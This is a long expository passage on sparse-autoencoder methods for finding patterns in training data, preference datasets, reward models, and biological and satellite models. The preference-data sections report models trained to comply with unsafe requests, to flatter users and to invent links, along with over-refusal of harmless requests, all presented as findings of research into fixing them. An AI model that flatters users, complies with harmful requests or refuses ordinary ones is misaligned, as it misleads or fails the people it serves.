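For comparison, they split 10,000 texts into ten batches and asked a language model for up to ten correlations in each. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each link.

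| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In a smaller test, shuffling the same 1,000 texts changed which correlations the language model found. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the language model could name only ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method could return any number of pairs. The researchers also knew which keywords to look for among those pairs, and someone who didn't would have to read through the list.

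On real collections, the SAE's pairs generally did better than the language model's when a judge checked them against the texts. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred together with software features because much of the collection comes from Stack Exchange.

### "I hope it is correct"

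The same method can link features of prompts to features of answers. Jiang and colleagues applied it to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompt features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas) correlated with answer features for "hope".

The researchers read the examples and found that answers to maths problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the same data proposed 100 correlations, but not this one. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers gave the model that wrote the answers. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

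So far, this finding described only the data. To find out what might trigger the phrase in Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues looked for further correlations and compared parts of the dataset, which gave them five properties of prompts to test. They had a language model write new prompts that varied in subject and in whether the problem had several parts, presented its information as a list, or described a character.

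Tulu-3 wrote "I hope it is correct" in answer to the new prompts, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. Some coding problems with several parts and a character also triggered the phrase. It was less common when a coding problem had one part and no character. Tulu-3 had therefore learned to associate the phrase with the form of a problem as well as with mathematics.

The phrase is so distinctive that the training data is almost certainly its source. But Jiang and colleagues did not retrain Tulu-3 without these examples, so they don't know whether deleting them would stop the model from using the phrase. They might also have found the phrase by counting repeated sentences in the answers, though not which prompts trigger it.

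### An SAE for pairs of answers

After this kind of fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preference data. Each example has a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Developers may first use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of the human judge in later training. The data rarely records why anyone preferred an answer, so a model can learn the wrong lesson from it.

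Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, adapted HypotheSAEs to this problem:

1. Turn both answers into dense embeddings and subtract one from the other. Much of what the answers have in common cancels out.
2. Train an SAE on the differences. It has only 32 features, with four active per pair on average. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some property and negative if the second does.
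3. Have GPT-5 label each feature from five pairs on which it is strongly active. Check the label on 300 other pairs, and drop the feature if the label doesn't fit.
4. Use a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning. The regression controls for the difference in length, because people often prefer longer answers.

The first three steps don't use anyone's choices, so developers can find out what the data could teach a model before paying people to choose between answers. For example, if both answers in every pair use bullet points, the data can't show whether people like bullet points.

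Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions for talking to a model about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model had to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model, so they capture much, but not all, of what can be predicted. In the Community Alignment dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% for four random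 inactive features.

### Unsafe and surprising preferences

The table shows some of the estimated effects, in percentage points. LMArena is the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
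| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

When Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers with the strongest activations, they found that people had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer. One answer in these pairs correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied. Disliking the refusals could have been reasonable if the requests had been harmless.

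*EvalTree* (2025) supports this finding without using an SAE. It used OpenAI's moderation tool to find LMArena pairs in which only one answer was toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 51% of these pairs and called 21% a tie, so the toxic answer won almost twice as often as the non-toxic one.

HH-RLHF rewards the opposite behaviour, so mixing the two datasets may give a model contradictory training on refusal. People can also disagree within one dataset. Most people in Community Alignment preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

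The result for sustainability was more surprising, because 75% of the people in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that people disfavored mentions of sustainability because they had little to do with what the users had asked, rather than out of hostility to the environment. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant to the question.

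Movva and colleagues tested whether changing the data would change a reward model. They trained one on LMArena data and measured its accuracy on a safety benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects such as mathematics.

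This is good evidence that the pattern affects reward models. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is less certain. They also found that the same correction would move 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain 112 points and overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Language models as judges

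Human judges are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to choose between answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge 27,734 pairs of answers from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They then trained an SAE on the differences between answers, as Movva and colleagues had.

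Eighteen of the SAE's 32 features had reliable labels, compared with four of 32 principal components. The two methods predicted the judges' choices about equally well. A neural network trained to predict the choices did much better, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the SAE, but at most six of the features taken from it had reliable labels. The SAE's readable features therefore leave out much of what influences the judges' choices.

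Language models judged unsafe answers more harshly than people did. When Claude and GPT-5.1 were the judges, fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it helped an answer about six points less than it did with human judges. All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced uncertainty, while people slightly preferred the latter.

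The researchers also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal and academic advice. GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal academic advice, and was less likely to prefer legal advice that encouraged people to file lawsuits or use surveillance technology. The two agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random choices. Either GPT-5.1 and Reddit users consistently reward opposite qualities, or some labels were reversed when the data was prepared. Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users preferred informal answers, which fits the first explanation, but the labels are worth checking.

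Wedgwood and colleagues describe biases that training data made from these judgments would contain. They did not train a model on the judgments, and a model trained on them might or might not pick up the biases.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can do well on its training data by learning a general rule or by memorising individual pairs of answers. To separate the two, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM and did the same with Community Alignment. For each dataset, each pair was included in 20 of the 25 training runs and left out of the other five. If the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning after training on the pair and a 30% chance otherwise, the pair's memorisation score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

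They found three patterns, mostly by using 84 properties chosen in advance, such as politeness and length, together with information about the users and models.

- The reward models memorised pairs in which people had strongly preferred one answer. It would be more useful to learn these from general rules and save memorisation for close calls.
- They learned details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, they favoured the style of particular chatbots. In Community Alignment, they did worse on unseen choices by people from a second round of recruitment.
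- On new pairs, they relied too heavily on simple signs of quality, such as length and compliance.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained an SAE on the differences between answers to look for properties they had not listed, and also trained it to predict how well the reward model did on each pair with and without that pair in its training data. In PRISM, the pairs with high memorisation scores often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. This fits the third pattern, because a model that usually scores longer answers higher has to memorise the exceptions. The pairs that the reward model did well on even without training on them tended to have long, neutral answers that did what the user asked. The features were much harder to tell apart in Community Alignment, where all the answers came from one model.

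This study tests what reward models learned, which an analysis of the data alone can't do. But Verhoeven and colleagues point out that their results are associations. They did not remove short answers or change the mix of chatbots to see whether the reward models improved.

### Predicting and changing the effects of training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the preference data of Dolci, an open dataset used to train the OLMo 3 models. They trained a model on this data with DPO, checked which patterns it had learned, and trained again with changes meant to stop the model from learning them.

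They used an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and grouped features that tend to be active together, because single features can be too narrow to represent a behaviour. They then searched the data in two ways. The first starts with a type of answer and looks for subjects where it is unusually common among the preferred answers. The second starts with a type of prompt and looks for what distinguishes the preferred answers to it. The second is important for behaviours such as refusal, which is desirable when the prompt asks for something dangerous but not when it asks for harmless advice.

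To test these predictions, the researchers compared the model's answers before and after DPO. Predictions that started from types of answer closely matched the actual changes in features, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). Predictions that started from types of prompt had an R² of 0.58, partly because some groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same SAE, so they don't show that the labels were right or that the changes extend to other prompts.

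Testing the model's behaviour gave more direct evidence. The features had suggested that Dolci taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on safety benchmarks after DPO. It also flattered users more when they presented speculative ideas about physics, and included more invented links in answers on sensitive subjects.

The researchers then tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

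- Data filtering. Remove the examples, or the individual tokens, that express the concept.
- Reward shaping. Subtract a multiple of the concept's score from the reward. If two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.6 and scores for heavy formatting of 1.0 and 0.2, subtracting half of each score gives both a reward of 1.5. The model then gains nothing from the formatting.
- Activation steering. Add the concept to the model's activations during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn to produce it.
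- Inoculation prompting. Ask for the concept in the prompt during training, then leave out the request afterwards. The model can then treat the concept as a response to the request instead of a general habit.

They first planted five traits, including a habit of bringing up goblins, by changing 5% of the training examples. All four methods could reduce these traits, although removing tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness than for goblins.

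For Dolci's own patterns, the results depended on how easily a concept could be separated from others. Trying to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced tables and emojis too. Using SAE features to identify the formatting caused fewer side effects but also reduced formatting less overall. A likely reason is feature splitting, since an SAE may have separate features for bold text in different contexts.

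The researchers tested safety on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the preferred answers made the model less responsive to the refusal direction afterwards, and steering on the rejected answers worked better.

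The narrower behaviours were hardest to change. The best method for each one reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. After the researchers removed preference examples containing questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage, so DPO may have strengthened a behaviour the model already had. Similarly, the model scored high on general tests of flattery before DPO, and even strong reward shaping only brought its scores back to about that level.

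## Generating scientific hypotheses from models of proteins, genomes and cells

Some models are trained on proteins, DNA or the activity of genes in cells instead of text. To predict a hidden part of a protein, for example, a model has to learn regularities in how evolution has shaped proteins, possibly including some that no biologist has described. An SAE trained on the model's activations gives researchers a list of features that may correspond to such regularities. A pattern found this way may itself be a discovery, whereas HypotheSAEs looked for patterns that predict an outcome such as clicks.

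### The procedure

1. Train an SAE on the activations of a model of proteins, genomes or cells.
2. Match its features with existing knowledge. Biologists have databases that record which parts of a protein do what, and which genes work together.
3. Examine the features that match nothing, and the places where a matched feature is active but the database has no entry.
4. Turn each candidate into a prediction that could fail, such as that changing a particular amino acid will stop a protein from binding zinc. Then test it.

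The results fall into three grades. A rediscovery is a feature that matches something biologists already knew. A new hypothesis is a specific claim that nobody has tested yet. A confirmed finding is a new hypothesis that has passed an independent test, usually in a laboratory.

A feature without a match may represent new biology, known biology that the database lacks, or nothing meaningful. Databases can be very incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi contained only about 350 patterns.

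### Matching features to annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Each SAE turned 320 numbers per amino acid into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations.

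Ordinary F1 scores don't work well for this comparison. One feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active nowhere else, so its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per domain. The feature was active in every such domain in the test, so its recall rose to 1 and its F1 rose from 0.02 to 1. A feature with a high score on this measure reliably marks a kind of domain, but it may be active on only a small part of each one.

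A feature or neuron matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer met this standard, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons. These counts exaggerate the difference because there are 32 times as many features as neurons; the matches amount to 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence for the SAE, since its features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15.

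Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the features matched a biological concept, but hundreds each matched a single kind of amino acid. A feature that detects one amino acid is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any biology. *RumiFold* (2026) includes a similar control for a model that predicts how proteins fold. Under its labelling rule, 13.7% of the SAE's features matched an annotation, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary.

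A language model can label the remaining features. Simon and Zou showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins that activated each feature to different degrees, then used its descriptions to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation with the actual activations was 0.72. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also used Claude, which added protein names, families and related pathways, according to *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* in The Scientist. These labels describe known biology, so they are rediscoveries. The study's senior author told MIT News that such features could reveal new biology.

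In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE for another protein model. How accurately the descriptions match the features matters more than how many there are.

### New hypotheses about proteins

Simon and Zou found a feature that was active on one amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot listed the pattern for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. InterPro, another database, does list it for that protein. This is therefore a rediscovery, since biologists already knew the protein had the pattern, but it is useful to the people who maintain Swiss-Prot because it revealed a missing annotation.

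Another feature was active on bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. For one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot records binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule right next to the amino acids that activate the feature. This led Simon and Zou to hypothesize that similar enzymes have binding sites in the corresponding places, which they say still needs validation.

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained linear probes to predict protein properties of interest from the SAE features of a larger version of ESM-2, then examined the features with the largest weights. The probe for predicting which proteins enter the cell nucleus relied on features for nuclear localisation signals, the short patterns that direct proteins there. One feature responded to both halves of a two-part signal even when the distance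 between them varied. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists had not known about these signals, the features would have given them a strong hypothesis. That is plausible, but a pattern is much easier to recognise as important when its function is already known.

The probe for thermostability, which is how well a protein withstands heat, mostly relied on amino acid counts. In one layer, the features that most strongly predicted stability detected arginine, tyrosine and leucine, while those that predicted instability detected glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. Biologists already knew that heat-stable proteins tend to contain less glutamine. An earlier layer had a more informative feature for water-repelling amino acids, which were also already known to help hold a protein's core together. The data came from 13 species, so amino acid counts might predict stability partly because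 they indicate which species a protein came from.

Some of the predictive features had no known explanation. One that predicted whether a protein is located in a membrane was mainly active on long runs of the amino acid alanine. Adams and colleagues suggest that it could reflect an undiscovered mechanism, biased data, or flaws in the SAE or ESM-2. Another feature was active on a binding site for ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. It predicted which human proteins hamster cells would fail to produce, which matters for drug manufacturing. The proposed explanation is that these proteins interfere with the hamster cells' metabolism. Both ideas are new hypotheses, and Adams and colleagues say experiments on unexplained features are a key next step.

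*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* narrows the search by fine-tuning the protein model on the property of interest before training the SAE. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Features associated with high melting temperatures included known stabilisers, such as the chemical bonds between pairs of cysteines, and some amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. The second group are new hypotheses that are unusually easy to test, because researchers can replace a single amino acid and measure the melting temperature again.

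### Evo 2 and the genome

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training a BatchTopK SAE on Evo 2's 26th layer and matching features to annotations with Simon and Zou's adjusted F1 score. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for protein structures, sites where gene-regulating proteins bind to DNA, and the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep when making a protein) and introns (the parts they remove). Biologists already knew about all of these. The features for exons and introns also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data.

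The best-known feature, number 19,746, is active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It is also active on CRISPR spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. When the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA, the feature remained active, so it must also respond to the surrounding sequence. It was also active in some places that had genes typical of a prophage but where standard software had not found one, which suggests the new hypothesis that these places are prophages the software missed.

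*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested this feature on a separate set of bacterial genomes. The feature worked cleanly on some, but on others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations. As with text, a trained classifier was better at finding something already known.

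Researchers in the Evo 2 project used the model to design DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions, and laboratory experiments confirmed the patterns. Other predictive models and a search procedure guided the designs. The experiments did not test SAE features. Goodfire says its attempts to steer Evo 2 with features are at an early stage.

### Gene regulation in Geneformer and scGPT

Geneformer and scGPT are models trained on measurements of how active each gene is in millions of single cells, with each gene as a token. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, which produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

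To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than chance would explain. Suppose a group contains 200 of 20,000 genes. A random set of 20 genes would include 0.2 of them on average, so an overlap of five is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer features and 29% to 34% of scGPT features matched at least one group. For example, one feature's top genes are all involved in cell division.

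These are rediscoveries on a large scale, but some of the headline figures are less meaningful than they seem. Kendiukhov reports that a standard linear method misses 99.8% of Geneformer's features. However, the comparison used only that method's 50 main directions in each layer, which could hardly match many of 4,608 features that point in nearly unrelated directions. Kendiukhov also reports that Geneformer fits 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions. That total combines 18 separate dictionaries, each with about four times as many features as dimensions because Kendiukhov chose that size.

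Knowing which genes belong together is not the same as knowing which genes control others. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. If one factor switches on both gene A and gene B, the two will tend to be active in the same cells, and a model can use A to predict B although neither affects the other. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect the control relationships:

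1. Take cells in which researchers have used CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of one gene. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 for transcription factors with known targets, with 20 cells for each.
2. Run these cells and untreated ones through Geneformer and its SAE, and find the features whose strength changes significantly.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than chance would explain.

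Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%), below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

The SAE had been trained on a single leukaemia cell line, in which many transcription factors may do little. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of these cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best of four layers, 5 of 48 factors passed, none of them among the original three. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or three would pass on average, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

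Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation comes from Geneformer rather than the SAE, but the evidence is incomplete. The second test changed the SAE's training data but not its size or design. Only two or three features changed per gene on average, which left little to compare with the known targets, and the target database omits many real targets. Running the same check on the raw gene measurements from those 20 cells would help, because if they don't reveal the targets either, the test is too weak to show what Geneformer has learned. Kendiukhov did not run the test on scGPT.

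Kendiukhov got a more positive result in a different experiment, which switched off single features in Geneformer. The median effect on predictions for genes in the feature's annotated group was 2.36 times the effect on other genes, so Geneformer does appear to use these groups. But a feature can be accurately labelled and affect the model's output without showing what controls what in a cell. Researchers can use such features to propose that genes work together, though they need stronger evidence before proposing that one regulates another.

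The unmatched features are hard to assess. More than 95% of them tend to be active alongside matched ones, but this is weak evidence that they represent related biology. Kendiukhov sorted the features of each layer into only 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would share a group with a matched one. Only 2–3% of the unmatched features formed distinct clusters with similar top genes.

### Choosing which features to study in Boltz-1

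With thousands of unmatched features, researchers need a way to decide which to examine first. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried prioritizing features that recur when the SAE is trained from a different seed. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to test 141 features that were active fairly rarely. For each feature, it saw four stretches of protein that activated the feature and one that didn't, and had to pick out the one that didn't. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Only 17 of the 141 features passed. Of the 17 features that were stable across seeds, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. Testing only the stable features would therefore have taken 1.9 evaluations per passing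 feature instead of 8.3, but it would have missed almost half of the features that passed.

However, Claude mostly relied on which amino acids activated the feature. A rule that compared only these amino acids was right slightly more often than Claude (36.3% compared with 34.3%), and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge also passed with this rule. Choosing features that mostly activate on one kind of amino acid worked better than choosing stable ones. Of the 25 features selected this way, 14 passed, and the method required only one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this filter after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other features. They recommend using odd ones out that have the same amino acids as the real examples, so that the judge has to consider more than amino acids.

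The next step was to turn descriptions into predictions. If a feature is active on amino acids that hold a zinc atom, the cysteines and histidines it is active on should be at known zinc-binding sites more often than other cysteines and histidines are. The comparison is limited to these two amino acids because they make up most of the zinc-binding sites, so a feature active on any cysteine or histidine would pass a comparison with all amino acids. Of the 16 descriptions with testable claims about context, 11 passed. One feature was active on 9 of the 23 occurrences of a pattern found in kinases, a large family of enzymes, and nowhere else in the proteins with that pattern.

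The stability filter would have discarded this feature and all four zinc features. Instability across seeds is therefore a poor reason to ignore a feature, at least in a search for specific patterns. All the confirmed descriptions are rediscoveries, because the test relied on existing annotations and something new would have none.

### Satellite images of the Earth

The same approach applies outside biology. Google's AlphaEarth model summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) split these numbers into 1,024 features, with 16 active per square on average. They compared the features with published maps of things like water, cropland and buildings, which they sorted into 20 groups.

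A typical single number in the embedding was related to 12 of the 20 groups, while 88% of the SAE's features were related to at most one. This may not mean that the features represent specific concepts, because the share was also high, at 89%, for an SAE with a frozen random decoder.

The reason is that most features are active too rarely to reach the required AUC for any large group. Benson and colleagues counted a feature as related to a group if its AUC was at least 0.65. A feature active on a share s of the group's squares and nowhere else has an AUC of 0.5 + s/2, so s must be at least 0.3. An average feature is active on only 16/1,024 = 1.6% of all squares. In fact, 80% of the SAE's features were related to no group. Training did greatly improve reconstruction. The trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen SAE.

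Three features chosen by hand seemed to divide forests and other woody vegetation into types that the usual maps combine. Of the places where one feature activated most strongly, 80% had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another feature, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. But climate varies gradually, so any compact region of forest will have a fairly uniform climate, and random compact regions of the same size matched the climate maps about as well. The features may therefore represent parts of the world rather than types of vegetation. The proposed types are at best new hypotheses, and Benson and colleagues say that field data would be needed to settle the question.

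### Experiments that could confirm a hypothesis

None of these examples has reached the third grade. The table suggests an experiment for some of the new hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Possible experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium at the suggested sites | Replace the amino acids at those sites and measure binding | Binding does not change |
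| Runs of alanine help to place a protein in a membrane | Shorten or replace the run and track where the protein goes | The protein still reaches the membrane |
| Certain proteins fail in hamster cells because they bind ATP | Disable the binding site and measure how much protein the cells make | Production does not improve |
| Certain amino acids stabilise nanobodies | Replace them one at a time and measure the melting temperature | The temperature does not fall |
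| AlphaEarth features separate types of woody vegetation | Survey plots in the same region and climate where a feature is active or inactive | The vegetation is the same |

Each experiment also needs a comparison, because replacing almost any amino acid can destabilise a protein. Researchers should make similar replacements at positions where the feature is inactive. If those replacements do as much damage, the feature has not helped to identify the important positions.
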